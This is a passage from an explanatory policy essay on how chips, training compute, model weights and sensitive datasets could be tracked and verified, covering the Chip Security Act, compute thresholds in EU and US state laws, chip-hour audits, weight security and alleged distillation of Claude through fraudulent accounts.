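She also objects to the slower timeline. The original bill's 180-day deadline for the first mechanisms became a year. Stronger mechanisms could take about four years, with two for the department to assess them and up to two more to require them. The bill also became less strict about reporting. The committee's version required the final rule to make companies tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is in an allowed place. Huizenga's June text only allows the rule to require this.

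Chips inside the United States are exempt. A smuggler who buys through a fake American customer, as the prosecutors in Texas allege some did, would therefore start with chips that nobody has to track.

As of early December 2026, the Act was close to becoming law. Eastland reported that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to include it in the defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines and would have US officials negotiate with allies before extending American restrictions to foreign toolmakers such as ASML. According to Lau and colleagues, lawmakers had also circulated provisions from a fourth bill, the BLADE Act, in November, but Eastland does not list it among those cleared.

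### Industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster recalls NVIDIA's representatives reacting in private with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

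NVIDIA's decision to require customers to install Fleet Intelligence is better evidence that location tracking is feasible than a remembered conversation is evidence that it isn't. It is still reasonable to call tracking "untested", because helping cooperative customers find their own chips does not show that the software would work against a smuggler with billions of dollars at stake. The bill partly allows for this by accepting audits and company statements as alternatives, which are neither new nor technically difficult.

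Another objection is that any tracking feature could become a security vulnerability. A flaw might let an attacker into a data centre, and a list of every advanced chip's location would interest foreign spies. Buyers may also fear that a chip that reports its location could be switched off from abroad. NVIDIA designed its software only to monitor chips, with no means of disabling them, and made the code open for inspection. Huizenga's text says that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, hardware changes or anything that meaningfully undermines cybersecurity. These measures address the fear of remote shutdown better than the fear of leaks, since the department would still collect the locations.

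Tracking also burdens honest buyers, who have to install software, receive auditors and explain broken chips. Some might prefer a supplier that requires less. In reply, the bill's sponsors suggest in *Chip Security Act* (Rep. Huizenga's office, 2025) that more countries could receive larger shipments with less paperwork if the United States could check where the chips were. The June text calls for the department to recommend such changes but does not guarantee any. It also lets the department waive the requirements if they burden American competitiveness too much and other conditions are met.

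Official estimates do not show how much of a burden tracking would be. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expected the cost to private firms to stay below the level that counts as significant in federal law. But this figure covers only what firms that need no export licence would spend on answering the government's questions. The office left out the cost of the tracking itself because conditions on a licence do not legally count as a mandate.

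Even if the Act works, it would only show that a chip had gone missing, as Infobae points out. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027, under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting. A stolen chip that stopped reporting would then be of little use to the thief. But a software fault or a political dispute could also shut down a legitimate data centre, so the industry's security objection would be much stronger against that law than against the Act.

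## How is computing work counted when it is divided?

A chip can stay where its owner registered it and still be used for months to train an undeclared model, so governments that want to regulate AI development also count the work that chips do. The usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Operations leave nothing that an inspector could weigh or number, so the count depends on records and on a decision about which operations belong to which model.

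### Estimating the operations

Two ways of estimating training compute appear in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). One starts from the hardware:

operations = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips actually reach. For H100s running at half of their 16-bit peak, 10<sup>26</sup> operations take:

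10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (989.5 trillion × 0.5) = 2.02 × 10<sup>11</sup> chip-seconds, or about 56 million chip-hours

A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, so this is 25,000 H100s for 94 days. The other method starts from the model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model learns, mostly its weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens also takes about 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

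In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) warn that estimates from the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two. The expected error in plutonium accounting is much smaller, at 1%. The researchers suggest that regulators compare the two estimates and treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, but a developer who reported half the true figure would probably pass that test.

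The Commission accepts any estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore honestly report 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations for a model that used 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is over the EU's main threshold.

### What the laws count

Once a general-purpose model's training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the EU's AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Its provider, usually the developer, must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

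California, New York and Illinois set the threshold ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup>. California's law took effect in January 2026, according to National Law Review. The other two laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Crossing any of these thresholds is legal but brings duties, such as assessing risks and publishing information about them.

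All four laws use a running total rather than the size of a single training run. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with the large run that gives it its general abilities, and anything the provider does to it afterwards belongs to the same model. Here is one model over two years, with invented figures:

| Stage | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 8.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 8.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
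| Training by trial and reward before release | 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Update a year after release | 1.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.05 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

The small update takes the model over the threshold, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that this will happen.

If a developer uses a model to generate 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, the total also includes the operations behind all 100. If it merges the weights of several models, it has to include the training of each. It can leave out safety tests and failed experiments. In distillation, where a small model learns from the output of a larger one, it can also leave out the training of the larger model.

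A developer could therefore train a parent model with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, never release it, and distil it into a product using a total of 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, including those used to generate the training material. The product would be below the threshold even though much of its ability came from the parent. The Commission could still designate it as a systemic risk because of its capabilities.

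The first version of New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. But the amendment the governor signed in March 2026 adopted California's definition of which models the law covers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

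### When somebody else continues the training

A running total of compute is harder to keep when a model passes from one company to another. The Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider with its own duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and an unrelated company then adds 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The total, 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, is above the threshold. But the first company stopped below the threshold, and the second added only 22% of the original amount, so it is not clear that either has to notify anyone.

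The Commission has some room to deal with such a case. Its one-third test is only indicative, and the deciding criterion is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The original developer also cannot avoid the threshold by hiring someone else to finish the model, because work done on its behalf counts as its own. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

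California's law has a similar gap. Its computing total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", according to the text in AGORA's collection of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the same rule in Illinois.

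But California defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power on the model. If ten independent companies each did a tenth of the training for a frontier model, on a literal reading none of them would be a frontier developer. The law combines the revenue of affiliated companies to determine who is a large developer, but it has no such clause for their computing power.

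By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. Among other things, it must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

### Three ways to divide the same work

Suppose that a developer has slightly more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to spend and divides them into ten equal parts.

It could train one model in ten successive stages. Each stage starts from the weights the previous stage produced, so the model keeps most of what it has learned. In the trillion-parameter example, each stage would cover 1.67 trillion tokens, and the finished model would have trained on all 16.7 trillion.

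It could instead train one model at ten linked sites at once. Each site trains a copy of the model on a tenth of the text. The sites regularly exchange and average the changes to their copies, so each copy also benefits from the text that the other nine have processed.

The developer could instead train ten unrelated smaller models. Each might have 316 billion parameters and train on 5.3 trillion tokens, which takes about 10<sup>25</sup> operations. There is no simple way to combine the ten into one model as capable as the trillion-parameter one.

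| Division | Operations in each part | Finished models | Operations behind each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten stages in a row | 10<sup>25</sup> | 1 | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Ten linked sites | 10<sup>25</sup> | 1 | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Ten unrelated models | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10 | 10<sup>25</sup> |

Under the splitting test described earlier, the stages and the linked sites recombine, but the unrelated models do not. A limit on each job would allow all three arrangements, because no part exceeds 10<sup>25</sup>. A limit on the developer's total computing would forbid all three, including the ten small models. To tell them apart, a regulator has to keep a separate running total for each model. The model is then the item in the accounts, and its total has to carry over from job to job and from company to company.

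If the developer later merged the weights of the ten small models, the EU rules would add up the computing used to train all of them. If it instead used their output to train an eleventh model, the rules would count the computing used to generate any of that output it kept private, but not the computing used to train the ten.

### Training across distant sites

Doing the ten stages one after another takes a long time unless the developer has a large data centre. With 25,000 H100s, each stage takes a little over nine days. With 2,500, each takes 94 days, and all ten take more than two and a half years. Linking ten sites of 2,500 chips each cuts the total to about 94 days, plus any time the sites spend waiting for one another.

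The loss depends mainly on how often the sites exchange their changes. Suppose that each training step takes ten seconds and that the sites have connections of 100 gigabits a second (invented figures). At two bytes for each parameter, the changes to a trillion-parameter model come to 2 terabytes, which take 160 seconds to send:

| Sites exchange changes | Work between exchanges | Waiting | Share of time spent working |
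|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 10 seconds | 160 seconds | 6% |
| After every 50 steps | 500 seconds | 160 seconds | 76% |
| After every 500 steps | 5,000 seconds | 160 seconds | 97% |

When the copies exchange less often, they drift further apart between exchanges, so the averaged model may learn less from each operation. The table does not include this effect.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances in distributed training to let many data centres act as one. They warn that several sites of around 5,000 chips could together do a large run. If there are no restrictions, they expect large runs to take place in a few big data centres, because developers have little reason to scatter the work. A state secretly breaking an agreement would have a reason to scatter it, so inspectors might have to watch fairly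 small sites as well. This is one of their reasons for tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres.

One proposal is to limit how fast data can enter and leave a group of chips. A group of 128, for example, could have fast internal connections and a very slow outside one. Such a group would need about 50 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations on its own. If its outside connection carried 10 megabits a second (an invented figure), the group could still send its users more than 300,000 tokens of text a second, at four bytes each, but it would need more than 18 days to send 2 terabytes of changes.

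That is a wide margin, but compression could reduce it. If a developer could shrink the changes a hundredfold, sending them would take about four and a half hours, and the groups could exchange them daily. Whoever set the limit would have to allow for such improvements, and inspectors would have to make sure that nobody added a second cable.

### An account in chip-hours

An inspector could check whether a data centre has secretly trained a large model by examining what its chips have been used for. Shavit proposed an early system for this in 2023. As Erben and colleagues summarise it, the chips would log their own activity, regulators would regularly inspect the logs, and supply-chain monitoring would help ensure that the system covered every chip. Erben and colleagues think the system could be highly effective, but the technology does not exist yet.

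Scher and Thiergart describe a version for data centres. The operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, and a verifier checks that it is correct. The operator then has to show that too few chip-hours remain for a prohibited training run.

Take a data centre with 30,000 H100s over 90 days. Its capacity is:

30,000 × 24 × 90 = 64.8 million chip-hours

The operator might declare them as follows (invented figures):

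| Declared use | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Answering users' requests | 36.0 |
| Training a declared model | 14.0 |
| Short experiments | 6.0 |
| Idle or under repair | 6.8 |
| Not assigned to anything | 2.0 |
| Total | 64.8 |

This calculation is a material balance that counts chip-hours instead of plutonium. The 2 million unassigned chip-hours would be enough for about 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, far below 10<sup>26</sup>. But the verifier also has to consider hours that the operator has assigned to uses that are hard to check. If the reports of experiments and idle time could also be false, 14.8 million chip-hours are in doubt, enough for about 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

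That is still only a quarter of what a prohibited run would need, but a year at that rate would produce 59.2 million doubtful chip-hours, more than the 56 million needed for 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The verifier therefore has to carry the doubtful hours forward from one period to the next, as nuclear accountants do when they add up the material unaccounted for over several years. She also has to add them up across data centres, since four similar sites would together have as many in three months.

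Baker and colleagues raise a similar problem in their 2025 report on verification. A system of checks is usually only as good as its weakest part, because a cheat will choose that part. But a cheat could also combine small violations of different kinds, such as some unexplained hours in declared data centres and some chips in a hidden one. Each might be too small to notice, even if together they provided enough computing for the cheat's purpose.

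The number of chip-hours needed for a prohibited run is also uncertain. An H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the EU counts every operation equally whatever its precision. A run that takes 56 million chip-hours with 16-bit numbers would therefore take only 28 million if a developer could train entirely with 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation. A verifier should base her estimate on the fastest plausible method. If distant sites wasted half their time, the 56 million chip-hours would become 112 million, which would help her.

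### Checking that the declared work is real

The account is useful only if the declared jobs ran for as long as the operator claims. In one of Baker and colleagues' proposals, the verifier reruns parts of the declared work on separate, secure chips and uses sensors to check for undeclared computing.

During training, the operator regularly saves a snapshot of the model and gives the verifier its digital fingerprint, a short string calculated from the file that changes if the file does. The verifier then picks a stretch of training at random and asks for the snapshot at its start, the training code and the data. If she reruns that stretch and gets the snapshot at its end, that part of the declaration is probably true. The operator must hand over the fingerprints before she picks, because otherwise it could prepare convincing files for only the stretches she had chosen.

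Suppose that the declared training run of 14 million chip-hours has 10,000 stretches of 1,400 chip-hours each. The earlier rule for sampling gives the amount of work for a 95% chance of picking at least one false stretch:

| False stretches | Reruns needed | Chip-hours | Time on 1,000 secure chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 30 | 42,000 | 42 hours |
| 100 (1%) | 296 | 414,400 | 17 days |

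A modest cluster could be used to detect big lies about a much larger cluster's work, but not small ones. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to activities that use thousands of chips for several months, partly because methods that sample and approximate may not distinguish a small violation from noise.

The secure cluster is difficult to arrange. If the United States and China were checking each other, both would have to trust that it would not leak their code or models, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The same program may also give slightly different results on different chips. And someone might design code and data that pass a rerun while concealing the work's real purpose. Baker and colleagues list tests for such deception among the unsolved research problems.

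An operator can also overstate the chip time that a real job needed. If it says that its chips trained the declared model at 30% of their peak speed, when they reached 50%, the job needed only 8.4 million of the declared 14 million chip-hours. The other 5.6 million are enough for 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the prohibited run. Rerunning the declared code helps to show how fast it runs, but the verifier also has to judge whether the operator made it slow on purpose.

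Inspectors can use power meters to test the claim that chips were idle. At 700 watts a chip, 6.8 million chip-hours of hidden work would use up to 4.8 gigawatt-hours, about a tenth of what all 30,000 chips would use at full power. A good meter should detect that. Meters are much less useful for telling one kind of work from another. Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to classify work by power consumption when a state is trying to deceive the inspectors, though temporary access to the code might make it feasible.

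Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work need little new technology. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well these methods would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are or how well they lie.

### One job reported as several

Reruns alone do not reveal that a training run has been divided. An operator could report ten stages of training one model as ten separate models, each trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Every rerun would match and the chip-hours would add up, because the operator would have done all the work it declared and misstated only whether the jobs were related.

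The evidence is in how each job begins. Training a new model starts from random numbers, while a later stage starts from weights that earlier training produced. A register could therefore require every job to start either from random numbers that the verifier can recreate or from the fingerprinted output of a declared job:

| Job | Starting point | Operations in this job | Running total for the model |
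|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random numbers | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 2 | Output of job 1 | 10<sup>25</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 3 | Output of job 2 | 10<sup>25</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 4 | Random numbers | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> |

Job 4 trains a new model, so it gets a new total. If the operator changed a single weight between jobs 1 and 2 to hide the connection, the fingerprint would no longer match. But job 2 would then start from a file that was neither random nor the output of any declared job, which would itself be suspicious.

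The same rule helps with linked sites. If one of the ten sites declared its share as a separate small model, a rerun would match only if the verifier also had the changes sent by the other nine. The operator would have to declare those changes or disguise them, for example as training data. Baker and colleagues propose devices that would record the data passing between chips, which would make the disguise harder to maintain.

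Such a register still depends on information about work done outside it. If a developer started from a model that someone else had published, the register would need an entry for that model and at least an estimate of its total computing work. If the first nine stages took place in a hidden data centre, the tenth would start from a file with no recorded history, and the verifier would have to assume the worst or ask for an explanation.

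A regulator can roughly check a developer's declared computing total by testing the finished model, however the training was divided. Larger training runs generally produce more capable models, so Erben and colleagues suggest estimating training compute from a model's test results. If a model performs like others trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations but has a declared total of 10<sup>25</sup>, the regulator should investigate. The declaration could still be honest, because better methods reduce the computing needed. If they cut it by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate cited earlier, two years of improvement could explain most of the tenfold difference.

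### What a cloud provider can see

Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which are therefore an obvious source of independent records. According to Erben and colleagues, providers already collect much of the data needed, because they use it for billing and monitoring performance. A provider can tell that a customer rented thousands of closely connected chips for three months, which suggests a large training run. It can also multiply the chips' speed by the rental time and an assumed utilisation to estimate the most computing the customer could have done.

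Regulators could also make providers check who their customers are, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. Providers would ask large customers about their corporate structure, their real owners and what they want the computing for. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required a basic version of these checks for foreign customers who trained highly capable models.

As with the US limit on rented computing, the weakness is that each provider sees only its own sales. If a customer rents 2,500 H100s from each of ten providers for 94 days, each provider sees 5.6 million chip-hours, or 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If providers had to report only customers who used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, none of the ten would report this one.

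The remedy is a shared record, as it was for purchases. If each provider reported customers above 10<sup>24</sup> operations to one authority, a customer would have to spread the work over at least 100 providers to avoid being reported. But a large total would not show whether the customer had trained one big model or ten small ones, so the authority would have to ask what each job started from.

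A provider might suspect from network traffic that work is being divided. Linked sites that exchange 2 terabytes after every 5,000 seconds of work would each send more than 3,000 terabytes over the 94 days. A customer who trains in successive stages needs to move the 2-terabyte file only once between one provider and the next, which is much less conspicuous.

Some developers own their data centres or belong to the same company as their cloud provider, so the provider's records are not independent. Jurisdiction is another obstacle for the EU, since about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest considering a voluntary system in which developers would ask their cloud providers for records to prove compliance, and the providers could refuse.

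## Can model weights and datasets be accounted for?

A cloud provider's records may show that a customer trained a large model, but not how many copies of its weights exist. Even a perfect count would miss a stolen copy, because the original file is still there and the accounts still balance. Copyable goods need a different kind of record, a problem that laboratories handling dangerous microbes faced before AI developers did.

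### Counting vials

The United States keeps a list of "select agents and toxins", which are pathogens and biological poisons that could severely threaten people, animals or crops. An organisation must register with the government before holding any of them, and the FBI vets the staff who need access. Between 2004 and 2010, more than 300 organisations registered and over 13,000 people received approval, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Fast Track Action Committee Report* (2015).

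Registered laboratories have to keep an inventory, but the US National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) questioned how much such an inventory can reveal. Living organisms multiply, so a thief needs only a minute amount from one vial to start a new culture. The number of vials would stay the same, and the loss from the opened vial would be too small to measure. The report concluded that undue reliance on counting leads to "false security and is counter-productive".

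The committee recommended controlling and recording access instead. It said a laboratory should know which organisms it has, where they are, who has access to them and when, and what they are for. That includes working material in dishes and laboratory animals as well as frozen stocks. The committee also wanted electronic identity cards and a log of everyone who enters and leaves.

The committee made two exceptions. Laboratories should still record quantities when they ship an organism to another site, since the sender and receiver can then compare the amount sent with the amount received. Laboratories should also keep recording amounts of toxins, which are poisons that organisms produce. A toxin cannot reproduce, so removing some leaves less behind, as with plutonium.

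A buyer could evade the controls on toxins by splitting a large purchase into small orders. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Report of the Working Group on Strengthening the Biosecurity* (2009) pointed out that the rules exempted small amounts and that nobody added up repeated orders from the same buyer.

### Why the inventories survived

Early reports from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the health agency that helps run the programme, provide some evidence for the committee's view. CDC's *Thefts, Losses, or Releases of Select Agents or Toxins* lists 28 reports of possible losses between February 2003 and the end of 2006. Ten came from laboratories that could not account for some vials, and investigators attributed all ten to poor record-keeping. That fits the idea that vial counts mostly find clerical errors, although the reports could not include thefts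 that left the count unchanged.

But an inventory has other uses. A count can reveal that an outsider has taken a whole vial, and emergency crews need to know what is in a building. The 2009 working group, which represented the main federal departments involved, wanted clearer inventory rules and at least one audit a year.

In 2015 the National Science and Technology Council recommended a compromise: laboratories would keep inventories of samples but would not be asked to measure how much of an organism each sample contained. The following year, according to CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2017), the government asked the public how a laboratory might know of a theft or loss without an accurate inventory. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 121.17 Records* still requires laboratories to have an accurate, current inventory of every agent in long-term storage.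 The Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Inventory of Select Agents and Toxins* calls for a written record of each stored sample, including what finally happened to it.

So the United States uses item-level accounting for the containers and access control for their contents. I would not call the vial count useless on this evidence, but it measures less than it seems to.

Access records show who had the opportunity to take something, but not who took it. One suggested remedy is a two-person rule, under which nobody handles the material alone. The directors of the major US maximum-security laboratories argued that this could make the work less safe, and preferred video monitoring. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found neither method effective as laboratories then practised it. According to the National Research Council, even a careful observer might miss the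 theft of a minute amount.

Records of destruction also need checking. Laboratories sometimes kill a pathogen to study it more safely, and the strict rules then no longer apply to it. In 2015 the US Defense Department accidentally sent out anthrax samples that may still have been alive, because the treatment meant to kill the bacteria had not fully worked. The CDC responded by requiring laboratories to kill pathogens with a method they have tested and shown to work.

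### What a laboratory can record about its weights

The file for a large model is big by everyday standards. With a trillion parameters at one byte each, its size is:

1,000,000,000,000 × 1 byte = 1 terabyte

That fits on a portable drive. At two bytes per parameter, as in the earlier example of linked sites, the weights would take up twice as much space.

A company that serves the model to customers needs many copies. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding 1 terabyte takes at least 13 chips, which means two servers with eight chips each. If the company runs the model on 10,000 such servers, it has up to 5,000 working copies, plus backups. All of these copies are legitimate, but a thief who took any one of them would have the whole model.

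The company can keep four kinds of record:

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised copies | Where the weights should be, and which copies nobody needs any more | Whether an unauthorised copy exists |
| Machines that hold them | Which hardware to guard, inspect and eventually wipe | Whether the weights are also on an unlisted machine |
| People with access | Who could have copied the file, and when | Whether one of them did, or whether someone else used their login |
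| Total data leaving the site | That an unusually large amount has left | What the data contained |

The list of machines comes closest to ordinary item-level accounting, because servers are physical objects with serial numbers. A laboratory can strengthen it by encrypting the weights and giving the key only to listed machines. A copied file is then of little use without the key, which the laboratory has to protect as carefully as the weights.

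The list of people with access is useful both before and after a theft. Suppose, for illustration, that each person on it independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the weights in a given year. With 1,000 people, the chance of at least one leak that year is 9.5%. With 50 people, it is 0.5%, and investigators would have far fewer suspects.

The record of outgoing data is an aggregate account, and it is more useful because the file is large. Sending 1 terabyte takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but more than nine days if the laboratory limits the connection to 10 megabits a second, which gives staff time to notice and stop the transfer. Like a gap in a material balance, a large unexplained transfer is a reason to investigate rather than proof of theft.

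None of these records can rule out theft. A deletion record has the same weakness as a record that a pathogen is dead, because staff can confirm that a listed copy is gone but cannot check copies they do not know about.

### Guarding the file

Because counting reveals so little, most of the effort goes into preventing copying. The standard reference is *Securing AI Model Weights* by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND. According to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a laboratory. It defines five levels of security to match attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states.

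A RAND newsletter highlights three steps that laboratories can take right away: reducing the number of people authorised to access the weights, setting up programmes to detect threats from their own staff, and hiring outsiders to simulate attacks. The first two resemble what the biologists' committee recommended. The third goes further, and without it a laboratory has little way to tell good security from undetected theft.

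Developers can also let customers use a model without giving them the file. In 2023, OpenAI said that it gave outsiders access to its most capable models through an online interface so that the weights and other sensitive information "remain controlled", according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Customers send questions and receive answers, while the weights stay on machines run by OpenAI or its partners. This means that few organisations hold authorised copies, but the statement is old and describes what OpenAI intended, not how its security performed in a test.

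Model weights are easier to guard than algorithmic insights, the methods and design knowledge that make AI systems better. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a laboratory can centralise its weights on secured servers. Insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and someone can pass one on in a brief conversation. An inventory of them would be close to meaningless, and a limit on outgoing data would do little to protect an idea that can be stated in one sentence.

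A thief who has the weights still needs chips to run them. With the numbers above, someone with 20 suitable servers could run ten copies, while the company runs 5,000 copies on its 10,000 servers. Accounting for chips therefore limits how much a thief can use stolen weights, though it cannot reveal the theft. It protects least where a few copies are enough to do harm.

### After publication

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. A list of authorised copies then has no purpose, because everyone is authorised. The developer can count downloads but not how many copies exist, because people can copy or delete the files they download. The developer also cannot recall the model if somebody later discovers a dangerous ability.

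An investigator can still confirm that a file is an exact copy by comparing its digital fingerprint with the published one, but she cannot locate the other copies this way.

The decision to publish a model's weights is therefore the last point at which controlling custody of them can have any effect. After publication, governments can restrict chips or particular uses of the model, but they cannot in practice restrict possession of the weights.

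### A limit on personal data

A control on datasets has to define how much data is enough to matter, because part of a dataset may be valuable on its own.

The US Justice Department did this for sensitive personal data in a rule that appeared in January 2025, in the Federal Register's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025). It restricts certain transactions, such as sales by data brokers, that would give China and other "countries of concern" access to large amounts of data about Americans. Ropes & Gray's *DOJ Issues Final Rule Restricting Flow of Bulk Sensitive Personal Data* (2025) lists the thresholds:

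| Type of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Other human "'omic" data, such as large-scale measurements of proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health | 10,000 people |
| Personal finances | 10,000 people |
| Covered personal identifiers | 100,000 people |

The thresholds are set in numbers of people or devices rather than bytes. This suits data that can be copied, because sending the same file twice gives the buyer no new information, and compressing it does not make it less revealing. The thresholds also depend on the type of data, and the limit for genomes is a thousandth of the limit for identifiers.

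The rule also adds up separate transactions. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 202.205*, data counts as "bulk" if it passes the threshold at any point in the preceding 12 months, either in one transaction or across several between the same US person and the same foreign or covered person. ("Person" here includes companies.) Suppose that an American company sells genomic data to one Chinese company three times, about different people each time:

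| Date of sale | People in this sale | Total over 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | 40 | 40 |
| 15 May | 35 | 75 |
| 20 September | 30 | 105 |

Each sale is far below the threshold, but the third brings the total to 105, so the rule applies. If the third sale took place the following February, the January sale would no longer count and the total would be 65.

The running total counts only transactions between the same two companies. As the definition is worded, if two unrelated American companies each sold the same buyer genomes from 60 people, neither total would reach the threshold, although the buyer would have genomes from 120. To detect this, each seller would need to know about the other's sales, as with purchases of radioactive sources. According to Cooley's *Understanding and Complying With the DOJ's Bulk Data Rule*, covered persons include foreign companies that are at least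 50% owned by a country of concern or another covered person. That helps a seller recognise a restricted buyer, but it doesn't help the seller find out what the buyer has already obtained elsewhere.

A 12-month window also suits some data better than others. A phone's location records become less useful as its owner moves or changes jobs, but a genome stays the same for life. A company that sent the genomes of 100 new people every 13 months would stay within the limit each time, yet it would have sent 1,000 genomes after about ten years.

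Even computing the total can be difficult. If the same 40 people appear in every sale, the natural reading is that the buyer has data on 40 people, not 120. To know this, the seller must compare names or identifiers, so an aggregate limit requires an item-level list. But the rule also covers anonymised and encrypted data, in which the seller may be unable to tell that two records describe the same person. A cautious company would then add up the numbers from each sale.

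The rule applies at the moment of transfer. Once a buyer in China has lawfully obtained a dataset, no American seller can count the copies made from it, so a transaction that crosses the threshold has to be caught before the data leaves.

### Small files of dangerous biological data

Thresholds of this kind assume that more data means more danger, which is reasonable for personal records but not for some biological data. A single file about a dangerous virus can be a concern, even if it describes only that virus.

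The difference in size is enormous. A human genome has about 3 billion letters. There are four possible letters, so each takes two bits:

3 billion × 2 ÷ 8 = 750 megabytes

Genomes from 101 people, the smallest number above the Justice Department's threshold, take up about 76 gigabytes. A virus genome of 200,000 letters, which is long for a virus, takes up 50 kilobytes, about 1.5 million times less and smaller than a typical phone photo. A volume limit low enough to stop the virus file would also stop almost everything else.

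Restrictions on such data would therefore have to depend on what a file contains. The select agent rules already take this approach to genetic material, covering nucleic acids that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, but they apply to physical molecules. A government that wanted to restrict the corresponding information would have to decide which sequences, or which measurements of how a pathogen behaves, are dangerous enough to include.

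That decision is harder than setting a threshold. Two experts can count the people in a dataset and get the same answer, but they may disagree about whether a set of measurements would help someone make a virus more dangerous. Some files may also be harmless separately and dangerous together. A list that is too broad slows research on vaccines and treatments. This sort of control also can't cover data that scientists have already published, for the same reason it can't cover published weights.

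The pathogen laboratories' method would suit new data that belongs on the list better than a quota. The holder can restrict access to approved researchers, record who uses the data and why, and let them run their analyses on the holder's computers and take away only the results. This would limit the number of copies, which matters more than the amount of data.

### Copying a model through its answers

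Someone can also copy part of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. Distillation, described earlier as a way for a developer to make a smaller model from its own larger one, also works on a competitor's model if the developer asks it a great many questions.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese AI companies of doing so in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February. It does not offer Claude commercially in China, and says the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service. It attributes the following numbers of exchanges to them:

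| Company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

Anthropic says it is highly confident in its claims, citing network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, corroboration from industry partners, but it has not published data that would let outsiders check them. It also has a commercial interest in stopping rivals, and it uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips, which it has long supported.

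If the figures are right, they show why a limit on each account would probably have missed the total. The average is:

16.55 million ÷ 24,000 = about 690 exchanges per account

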